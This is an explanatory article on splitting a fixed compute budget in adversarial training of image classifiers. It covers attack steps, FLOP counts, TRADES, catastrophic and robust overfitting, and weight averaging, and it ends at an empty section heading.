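# How to split a fixed compute budget in adversarial training

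## What adversarial training costs and what a budget can buy

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by training it on images that an attack has altered to fool it. In the early 2010s, researchers described how a change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network give the wrong label. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A network trained in the ordinary way got 95% of the unaltered test images right, but none under attack. A network of the same size trained on attacked images got 46% right under that attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 87%.

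That second network also took about seven times as long to train, because the attack has to run again each time an image comes up. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists time efficiency among the field's four main challenges. Anyone with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose how to divide it among a stronger attack, more passes over the data, a larger network, and extra images from a generative model.

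### The objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual mathematical form, which nests one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. L is the loss, which grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct label. The attacker picks δ, a change to the image, to maximize the loss, and training picks θ to minimize that worst-case loss. The perturbation limit ε caps the change to any one pixel. On CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255, so a colour value can change by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs, it is usually 4/255.

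Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. Each step applies

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. At each of K steps, the attack uses only the gradient's sign to move every pixel by a fixed amount α, then applies the projection Π, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With one step of size ε, this is the older fast gradient sign method.

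Mądry and colleagues justified relying on PGD, a simple attack, with an experiment. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack, so the number means little unless the attack is specified. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that plain PGD can greatly overestimate it. One failure occurs when a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, because the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the network's raw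 outputs by a constant doesn't change its predictions, but on one published defence it was enough to make the attack work again.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps;
- the same method on a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, again for nine classes;
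- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models this way and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, and most of the headline numbers in this field come from it. By mid-2026 it held 98 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), and the top one has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. AutoAttack can overstate robustness. The second-place model scores 75.28% under it but 73.10% under a stronger attack. Some papers also run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images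 and omits FAB, which raises its figures about half a point above the leaderboard's, so gaps of that size between papers are best ignored.

### TRADES

Many of the strongest CIFAR-10 models use a variant of the objective called TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

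The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far the attack can push the network's prediction from its prediction on that image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a small network (ResNet-18), raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 44.7% to 50.6%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 87.0% to 81.7%.

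TRADES also changes the attack, which now perturbs the image to change the network's prediction without using the label. This requires the network's output on the clean image first, which adds a little compute.

### The price of one training image

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) calculates the compute for adversarial training in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network from image to prediction.

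A backward pass takes one or two of these units, depending on which gradients it computes. At each layer, it can compute the gradient for the weights, which the training update needs, and the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer before it needs. Each takes about as much compute as the forward pass. Ordinary training needs both, so it takes 1 + 2 = 3 units per image. An attack doesn't update the weights, so it needs only the input gradients, back to the image. Its backward pass takes about 1 unit, and a whole PGD step takes about 2.

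Other papers use the same rule. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), a paper on attacks against vision-language models, used it to estimate the compute for a training run that mixed frozen and trainable networks. The estimate was 12.88 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ floating-point operations), within 2% of the measured 13.1. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also counts two forward passes per attack step for language models.

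For one image under TRADES, the count of Bartoldson and colleagues runs as follows:

- 1 forward pass on the clean image, for the prediction that the attack tries to move;
- 2K for the K attack steps;
- 2 forward passes to compute the loss, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image;
- 4 for the backward pass, which is twice the usual 2 because the loss depends on both images.

The attack takes 2K + 1 and the loss takes 6, which makes 2K + 7. At the customary K = 10 that is 27 forward passes, nine times the price of ordinary training, and the FLOP counter in the software library PyTorch gave them the same 27. (One pass is waste: the clean prediction gets computed twice, and tidier code could reuse it.)

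| Attack steps K | Attack (2K + 1) | Whole image (2K + 7) | Multiple of ordinary training | Share spent on the attack | Images for the price of one at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 3.7 | 45% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 4.3 | 54% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 11 | 17 | 5.7 | 65% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 21 | 27 | 9.0 | 78% | 1.0 |

The last column has a limit because the TRADES loss takes six passes even with a one-step attack, so weakening the attack can free up at most a factor of three in compute. Without TRADES, when the network trains only on the attacked image, the total is 2K + 3 passes. That is 23 passes at ten steps and 5 at one, which raises the limit to 4.6.

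### From one image to a whole budget

Two more quantities turn the price of an image into the price of a run. N is the number of parameters in the network. D is the number of examples seen, which is the number of epochs (passes over the data) times the images per epoch, so an image that comes up 200 times counts 200 times. Then

FLOPs = (2K + 7) × c × N × D

where c is the number of FLOPs that a forward pass spends per parameter.

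For language models, c is about 2, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. With three passes per token, this gives the rule that training takes 6ND FLOPs for N parameters and D tokens. For the image networks used here, c is much larger, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. The WideResNet, the usual architecture in this work, has three groups of layers, which operate on grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 positions. The number of channels doubles from one group to the next, so the groups hold parameters in a ratio of roughly 1 : 4 : 16. The average parameter is therefore applied at about (1×1024 + 4×256 + 16×64) / 21 ≈ 146 positions, and at two FLOPs per position, c is a little over 290.

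Depth and width cancel out of this calculation, so the same constant works for small and large WideResNets. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) supports this. Its WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers deep, 10 times the base width) has 36 million parameters and uses 10.5 billion FLOPs per forward pass, while its WideResNet-70-16 has 266 million parameters and uses 77.6 billion. Both use about 290 FLOPs per parameter.

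The product of 290 and 27 is 7,830, close to the coefficient in the rule that Bartoldson and colleagues use, FLOPs ≈ 7822 N D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples seen. They checked the rule against more than 9,000 observations from their own training runs, and it was never off by more than 1%. For their best model, with N = 366 million and D = 500 million, it gives about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

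The constant c holds only for WideResNets on 32×32 images with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss. Doubling the height and width of the images quadruples c. The factor of 27 is just as specific, but it is now used without that context. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), for example, multiplies the forward cost by 27 to get its training totals.

Take a modest run as an example: the WideResNet-28-10 with ten-step TRADES for 200 epochs of 50,000 images, or 10 million examples. Each image costs 27 × 10.5 billion ≈ 284 billion FLOPs, and the run costs about 2.8 × 10¹⁸. Now cut the attack to two steps. An image costs 11 × 10.5 billion ≈ 116 billion, and the same budget stretches 27/11 ≈ 2.5 times as far. It could pay for:

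- 24.5 million examples, or about 490 epochs, on the same network;
- a network of 88 million parameters on the same 10 million examples;
- some of each, for instance 56 million parameters and 15.7 million examples.

Doubling either N or D in the equation doubles the compute, but they may not improve robustness equally. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of runs to find the best split between them. Whether the trade improves robustness depends on how much the eight omitted attack steps would have added, which can't be calculated from the equation.

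### Other ways of counting

Few papers count compute the way Bartoldson and colleagues do, and the differences are big enough to change conclusions. Debenedetti and colleagues had a profiler that could only measure forward passes, so they counted every backward pass as two forward passes, including those inside the attack. This makes an attack step 3 units when it should be about 2. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that K-step training needs "roughly K+1 times more computation" than ordinary training, which treats each attack step as a full training step. *SORA* (2026) counts the same way, with 11 forward and 11 backward passes for ten-step PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) puts the slowdown at K times.

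These rules give quite different savings for a cut from ten steps to two. The first two rows are for TRADES and the rest are for plain adversarial training.

| Rule | Cost at K = 2 (ordinary training = 1) | Cost at K = 10 | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K + 7 passes | 3.7 | 9.0 | 2.5× |
| 3K + 7 passes (every backward pass costs 2) | 4.3 | 12.3 | 2.8× |
| 2K + 3 passes | 2.3 | 7.7 | 3.3× |
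| K + 1 times ordinary training | 3.0 | 11.0 | 3.7× |
| K times ordinary training | 2.0 | 10.0 | 5.0× |

Taking "K times" at face value therefore always overstates how much compute a weaker attack frees up. A two-step attack appears to free up five times the compute, but with TRADES the true figure is about half that.

A published figure is easy to convert when the loss and the number of steps are known, and otherwise it takes some guessing. A ten-step TRADES total from Debenedetti and colleagues should be multiplied by about 27/37, a cut of roughly a quarter, to match the count of Bartoldson and colleagues. The factor is approximate because Debenedetti and colleagues report that TRADES adds 30% to the compute at one step and 8% at ten. Their own rule, applied to the six-pass loss above, gives 67% and 12%, so their code evidently runs fewer passes.

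One set of timings fits the 2K + 3 count best. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, Shafahi and colleagues needed 811 minutes for ordinary training, 2,053 for two-step adversarial training and 5,157 for seven-step. The adversarial runs therefore took 2.5 and 6.4 times as long as ordinary training. The 2K + 3 count predicts 2.3 and 5.7, while K + 1 predicts 3 and 8. The ratio between the two adversarial runs is what matters when trading steps for something else. It was 2.5, compared with predictions of 2.4 from 2K + 3, 2.7 from K + 1 and 3.5 from K alone.

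*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) likewise models the time per epoch as a fixed amount plus a constant for each step. Its figures work out to roughly 5.5 seconds plus 2.6 per step. Each step therefore takes a little under half the time of an ordinary epoch, whereas counting passes would give two-thirds. The gap between seconds and FLOPs depends on hardware and batch size, but a linear model with a fixed overhead looks right.

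### Costs outside the equation

The equation covers one training run. Debenedetti and colleagues state that their totals exclude the compute used to generate synthetic images and train the generator, which they consider negligible next to adversarial training. They also leave out the validation after each epoch.

Evaluation can take a lot of compute. An image that survives all of AutoAttack goes through 100 steps of the first attack, 900 of the second, 900 of FAB and 5,000 random queries. At two forward passes per gradient step and one per query, that is at least 8,800 passes. If 70% of the 10,000 test images survive, one evaluation takes more than 60 million passes, compared with 270 million for the entire 10-million-example training run above. For a run of 500 million examples, the same evaluation is negligible. Because AutoAttack takes so many passes, both teams use a 40-step PGD attack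 for routine measurements. It takes about 80 passes per image, and Bartoldson and colleagues report that the resulting accuracies are about one point above AutoAttack's.

The compute used to search for good settings is harder to estimate and probably larger. Before their main experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues trained preliminary models to choose the learning rate and batch size, and found that the best values depend on the amount of data. The best learning rate was 0.3 for up to 10 million examples, 0.2 for up to 200 million, and 0.1 for 300 million. Anyone who moves compute from attack steps to data may have to tune again. In total, Bartoldson and colleagues used 238 training runs and over 10²² FLOPs, around seven times the compute for their best model. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models in more than ten thousand GPU hours. One of their larger configurations, 400 epochs of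 ten-step TRADES, takes over 16 days on four Nvidia V100 GPUs. They had no compute left to repeat runs, so their results have no confidence intervals.

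## Attack steps: how strong the training attack needs to be

Each PGD step adds compute equal to about two forward passes per training image, but later steps strengthen the attack much less than early ones. If the gradient were the same everywhere within the perturbation limit, one step of size ε would solve the inner maximisation exactly. Later steps help because the loss surface is curved. Each one recomputes the gradient at the current position and reverses any pixel changes that were going in the wrong direction.

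Adversarial training tends to flatten that curvature, which leaves little to correct. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Until the network's robustness collapsed at about epoch 23, a full PGD attack never raised the average loss more than 5% above the level a single step reached.

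Attacks at test time show the same pattern. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that PGD needed a median of three steps to change an ordinary ImageNet network's prediction at ε = 4/255. On adversarially trained networks, most of the images that PGD can break also fail early, though a few take thousands of steps. On an image that it can't break, PGD with a fixed step size often ends up cycling between the same few points on the edge of the allowed range, after which extra steps change nothing. A training attack needs a high loss rather than a wrong label, so these counts are only a rough guide to K.

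### Step size and the smallest useful K

K steps of size α can move a pixel by at most K × α, so the attack can reach the perturbation limit only if

K × α ≥ ε, which means K ≥ ε/α

With α = 2/255, a common choice at ε = 8/255, an attack that starts from the clean image needs at least K = 4 steps to reach the full ε. Cutting such an attack from ten steps to two without changing α limits the training perturbations to 4/255, half of what the test attack will use. So α has to grow as K shrinks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used α = ε/5 for ten steps and ε/2 for two.

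Many versions of PGD start from a random point within the limit instead of from the original image, which raises the bound. A pixel that starts at −ε has to travel 2ε to reach +ε, so guaranteeing that it reaches the edge takes K ≥ 2ε/α. With two steps of ε/2 from a random start, the average pixel gets only three-quarters of the way to the limit, even if its gradient never changes sign. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 45.1% robust accuracy from that setting, 48.1% after doubling α, and 48.4% with α = ε/2 and no random start, measured on 1,000 test images using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. They suspect that a badly chosen α also explains why another team's three-step baseline reached only 32.5%, even under a weaker test attack.

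If the steps add up to exactly ε, an attack that starts from the original image can move a pixel to the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. With two steps of ε/2, a pixel whose gradient changes sign between the steps ends up back where it began. Ten steps of ε/5 add up to 2ε, so a pixel can go the wrong way twice and still finish at the limit.

The version of PGD inside AutoAttack avoids the problem by setting its own step size. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, train with it because it needs no retuning when K or ε changes. They compared it with plain PGD by training ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 29 million parameters, for 50 epochs with two attack steps. The self-adjusting attack raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.4% to 46.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 72.8% to 71.0%.

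### One step and catastrophic overfitting

One-step training is the oldest form of adversarial training, but for years researchers dismissed it because its networks weren't robust to PGD. *Fast is better than free* revived it in 2020. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one step from the original image gave 0% robust accuracy under PGD, while one step from a random start gave 44.0%. Enlarging the random-start step to 10/255 raised this to 46.1%, after 12 minutes of training on one GPU. Seven-step training reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes, partly because it ran for 40 epochs instead of 30.

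Robust accuracy rose with the step size α up to 10/255 but dropped to zero above 11/255. A single step would need α = 16/255 to reach the edge of the perturbation ball from every random start, which is well inside the range where training fails. Two steps can reach the edge with α below that range.

*Fast is better than free* named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Within an epoch or two, accuracy under PGD falls to zero while accuracy under the one-step training attack jumps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced it to a breakdown in the condition that makes a single step work, a nearly constant gradient around each image. They measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. It equals 1 if the loss is perfectly linear there and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In their run, alignment fell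 from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, while accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. The loss surface had become so sharply curved that the single step produced harmless perturbations, so the network was in effect training on easy images.

Even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed in the same way at ε = 10/255. One of its filters had turned into an edge detector that amplifies small noise, and setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 back to 0.71. In deep networks, no particular filters could be identified as the cause.

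The same experiments cast doubt on the original explanation, from *Fast is better than free*, that a random start helps by making training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed that variety from ten-step training by forcing every pixel change to exactly +ε or −ε, and robust accuracy barely changed (50.6% against 50.5%). They argue that the random start works by making the average change smaller. With early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random-start version.

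The risk of collapse rises sharply with ε because the linear approximation is less accurate over longer distances. In 30-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, plain FGSM worked up to ε = 6/255. With a random start, it worked up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Two-step training worked at 8/255, but at 16/255 its robust accuracy averaged 9.9% over five runs with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs collapsed. Ten-step training reached 33.2% at 16/255.

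Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse and gave one-step training 28.9% at 16/255, but it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, which cancels most of the time saved by using one step.

Training on ImageNet was less prone to collapse at the usual ε values. A ResNet-50 trained with plain FGSM didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, which is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern. The ImageNet runs took too much compute to repeat, so this reversal may be due to chance.

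### When one step is safe

One-step methods have improved a lot since then. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast methods in one codebase and compared them with multi-step PGD training. Every run used ε = 8/255, a ResNet-18 or close variant, 100 epochs and no extra data, with three random seeds. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) added another method under the same protocol in November. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy with its standard deviation over seeds. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. "PGD" in the table means multi-step training with weight averaging, the strongest multi-step baseline.

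| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 117 min |
| Pan's method (2026) | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 | 63 min |
| LIET (2025) | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 43 min |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 49 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 94 min |
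| One step, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 32 min |

The best one-step methods now come within half a point of multi-step training on CIFAR-10 in roughly half the time or less. NuAT's success on one dataset doesn't carry over to the next. The results also make the weaker methods look better than they are, because every run keeps the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% on CIFAR-10 only because this selection picks a checkpoint from before the collapse.

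On CIFAR-10, the random-start recipe from 2020 performs worst in the table. Its results varied by about half a point between seeds in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs, but the standard deviation is more than five points in the benchmark's 100-epoch runs. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, so run length may not be the cause. If longer runs do make the results vary more, that would be a problem, because the reason to cut attack steps is usually to free up compute for a longer run.

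Pan also gives the most detailed account of a collapse. Pan saved the network's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights, which many training recipes already keep. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along this line, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Training doesn't recover by itself because the loss is almost flat in the direction that destroys robustness, so its gradient hardly pushes the weights back.

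The fix is to reset the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan's underlying method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The result can also depend on the threshold. On one seed, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 triggered the reset an epoch too late, and the run finished at 7.9%. Another run of the underlying method lost its test robustness without any drop on the held-out images, so the reset would not have triggered.

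Researchers still don't agree on what causes the collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, attribute it mainly to images that the network classifies with low confidence. This fits Pan's data, in which the images with the smallest margin for the correct class lost their robustness first. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as related to backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that many of the fast methods can still collapse.

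On this evidence, one step is reasonably safe at ε up to about 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. At 8/255, one-step training needs one of the newer methods and a check with a multi-step attack every epoch. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images takes about 20,000 passes, less than a tenth of a one-step epoch. But the 2026 results all come from a network of about 11 million parameters trained on around 5 million examples, while Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model, with 366 million parameters, on 500 million. Whether one-step training stays stable at that scale is unknown.

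### What more steps add at equal epochs

The cleanest comparisons change K and keep everything else fixed, including the number of epochs. The CIFAR-10 rows below come from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255, with five seeds. The ImageNet rows come from Singh and colleagues at ε = 4/255. They started from weights already trained on unaltered images, used heavy data augmentation, and evaluated with AutoAttack on 5,000 test images. The last column uses the 2K + 3 count for plain adversarial training.

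| Setting | Steps | Robust accuracy | Gain in points | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 30 epochs | 1 → 2 | 45.1% → 48.4% | 3.3 | 1.4× |
| CIFAR-10, 30 epochs | 2 → 10 | 48.4% → 50.0% | 1.6 | 3.3× |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T, 50 epochs | 1 → 2 | 46.4% → 47.5% | 1.1 | 1.4× |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T, 300 epochs | 2 → 3 | 49.5% → 50.2% | 0.7 | 1.3× |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, 250 epochs | 2 → 3 | 56.1% → 56.3% | 0.1 | 1.3× |

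On CIFAR-10, going from one attack step to two gives two-thirds of the gain from going to ten, for a ninth of the extra compute. The other eight steps together add 1.6 points, or about 0.1 per forward pass, compared with 1.7 per pass for the second step.

The ImageNet gains are smaller still. On ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters, the third step gains seven of the 5,000 test images, a difference that another random seed could easily erase. Singh and colleagues conclude that two steps are a good compromise, and most of their networks use two. They ran the one-step comparison to check whether the stronger attack explained their lead over earlier work, which often used one step. The difference was 1.1 points, which explained little of the lead.

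### Why a smaller ε needs fewer steps

The curvature argument also predicts how the useful number of steps changes with ε. For a small change δ to the image, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The first-order term grows in proportion to ε, and the curvature term grows with ε². Halving ε halves the first and quarters the second, so the part of the loss that a single gradient misses becomes half as large relative to the part that it catches. Recovering the missed part is the job of the later steps, and at ε = 4/255 there is less of it to recover. The distances are shorter too: two steps of 2/255 reach a limit of 4/255, while a limit of 8/255 needs four of them.

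As this predicts, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they tested on CIFAR-10, from FGSM to ten-step PGD, performed almost equally for ε up to 6/255. The differences grew at larger ε. With GradAlign to prevent collapses, two-step training trailed ten-step training by 2.3 points at 8/255 and by 3.4 points at 16/255, where both were much less accurate.

The argument is safest within one dataset. An ImageNet network takes 224×224 images, which have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so changing every pixel by 4/255 on ImageNet is a change 3.5 times as large in Euclidean distance as changing every pixel by 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The small gains in the ImageNet rows are probably due partly to the data and the training recipe, as well as to ε.

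### Equal epochs and equal compute

All the comparisons in the last table hold the number of epochs fixed, so the run with more steps also uses more compute. They show that more steps help when the extra compute is not counted. Someone with a fixed budget needs to know whether adding a step helps more than other uses of the same compute, the simplest of which is training for more epochs with the weaker attack.

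*Fast is better than free* compared methods directly by finding the fewest epochs each needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with three runs at each training length. All methods used the same GPU, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each. Seven-step training needed 10 epochs and one-step training needed 15, so the stronger attack helped per epoch. But the seven-step run took 17.5 minutes and the one-step run took 6.3. Some of that gap comes from the code, since a seven-step epoch took 4.1 times as long as a one-step epoch, compared with the 3.4 times predicted by the 2K + 3 count. Even at the predicted ratio, seven-step training would need 2.3 times the compute to reach the same target.

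The best number of attack steps depends on the target. One-step training reached 46.1% after 30 epochs, while seven-step training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, enough time for more than 160 one-step epochs. It seems unlikely that running one-step training that long would reliably close the gap, because the random-start method was erratic at 100 epochs in Pan and Yao's benchmark. So a weak attack is better when the budget is small, and with a larger budget the outcome depends on whether training with the weak attack stays stable.

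The benchmark doesn't compare methods at equal compute. Pan and Yao trained the same network for 100 epochs with every method, so LIET finished 74 minutes before multi-step PGD on CIFAR-10, and the time saved went unused. PGD therefore took 2.7 times as long to train for its half-point lead.

Singh and colleagues count the passes per image for their ImageNet runs and note that 50 epochs of two-step training take as much compute as 75 epochs of one-step training, but their one-step run lasted only 50. Their other runs allow a rough estimate of what the extra epochs would have added. With two steps, going from 50 to 300 epochs raised ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 49.5%. If each proportional increase in epochs adds the same amount, spending the second step's compute on more one-step epochs would add about 0.4 points, whereas the second step added 1.1. The third step added 0.7 points, against an estimated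 0.3 for the same compute in epochs. For the larger ConvNeXt-B, more epochs would have helped more than the third step, which added 0.14 points against about 0.3 for epochs by the same estimate.

These estimates rest on two points per curve and one run per point, so they only suggest that the second step is worth its compute on ImageNet and that the third is doubtful on larger networks. They also leave out other uses of compute. A larger network may help more than an extra step or epoch, which is why the 320-run grid of Debenedetti and colleagues varies the number of steps together with the network. For the same reason, the point at which an extra step is worth its compute depends on how well the rest of the budget is used. K can also change during a run, with a short phase of stronger attacks following a long phase of weak ones.

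## Training epochs and generated images

Training for more epochs and adding new images both increase D, the number of examples seen, at the same training FLOPs per example, but they affect robustness very differently. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images, extra epochs soon stop improving robustness and then reduce it. Since 2021, the best results have come from adding millions of generated images.

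### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained image classifiers get worse on test images if they train too long, which usually doesn't happen with ordinary classifiers. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut and dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images was still falling.

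They named this robust overfitting. It differs from catastrophic overfitting because robustness declines gradually over many epochs, and the decline also happens with multi-step attacks. The table gives the robust accuracy they measured on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The final accuracy is an average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ε | Best during training | At the end | Drop in points |
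|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another team had released. Its accuracy varied by nearly nine points over the last five epochs.

Lowering the learning rate more smoothly gave a smoother decline and a lower peak. Penalizing large weights didn't solve the problem, and neither did blanking out a patch of each training image (cutout) or blending pairs of images (mixup). Rice and colleagues got the best result with the simplest remedy, which was to hold out 1,000 training images and keep the checkpoint that was most robust on them. With a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% of the best checkpoint in the run, while cutout and mixup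 ended at about 51%.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the progress reported by newer methods. TRADES had reached 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, using a checkpoint from the middle of training. When Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint for plain PGD training the same way, it reached 57.7% under the same attack.

Most of the compute in a long run can be wasted. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the real images alone, once for 400 epochs and once for 800. The best checkpoints came at epochs 86 and 88, with 54.6% and 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. So 78% of the compute in the shorter run and 89% in the longer one came after the best checkpoint, and doubling the budget made the result slightly worse. By the last epoch, both networks had fallen below 45%.

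### Averaging weights and mixing images

Weight averaging gets somewhat more out of the same 50,000 images. After each training step it updates a second copy of the weights, θ′, which is the copy used at test time:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, used a weight-averaging decay of τ = 0.999 when training on real images alone. The average therefore mostly reflects the last 1,000 steps, which is about ten epochs with their batches of 512 images. That is too short to prevent robust overfitting over a hundred epochs, and they found that the averaged weights also lost robustness, though more slowly than the unaveraged ones.

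They suspected that weight averaging helps most when the averaged checkpoints are about equally robust. They tested this with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Without averaging, CutMix was no better at its peak than the usual random cropping, but it didn't overfit. With averaging, its robust accuracy kept rising to the end of training. Over ten runs each, the WideResNet-28-10 averaged 57.5% with CutMix and 54.4% with ordinary cropping, and the larger WideResNet-70-16 gained a similar amount. Rice and colleagues had concluded that this kind of augmentation gives no benefit beyond early stopping. Weight averaging appears to explain the different result.

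CutMix adds almost no compute, so it is worth using on a small real dataset. Its advantage shrinks with more data. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images from the web, CutMix lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by one point but raised the larger one's by 0.7 points. When Wang and colleagues used a million generated images, CutMix lowered robust accuracy by half a point.

### Why robustness needs more data

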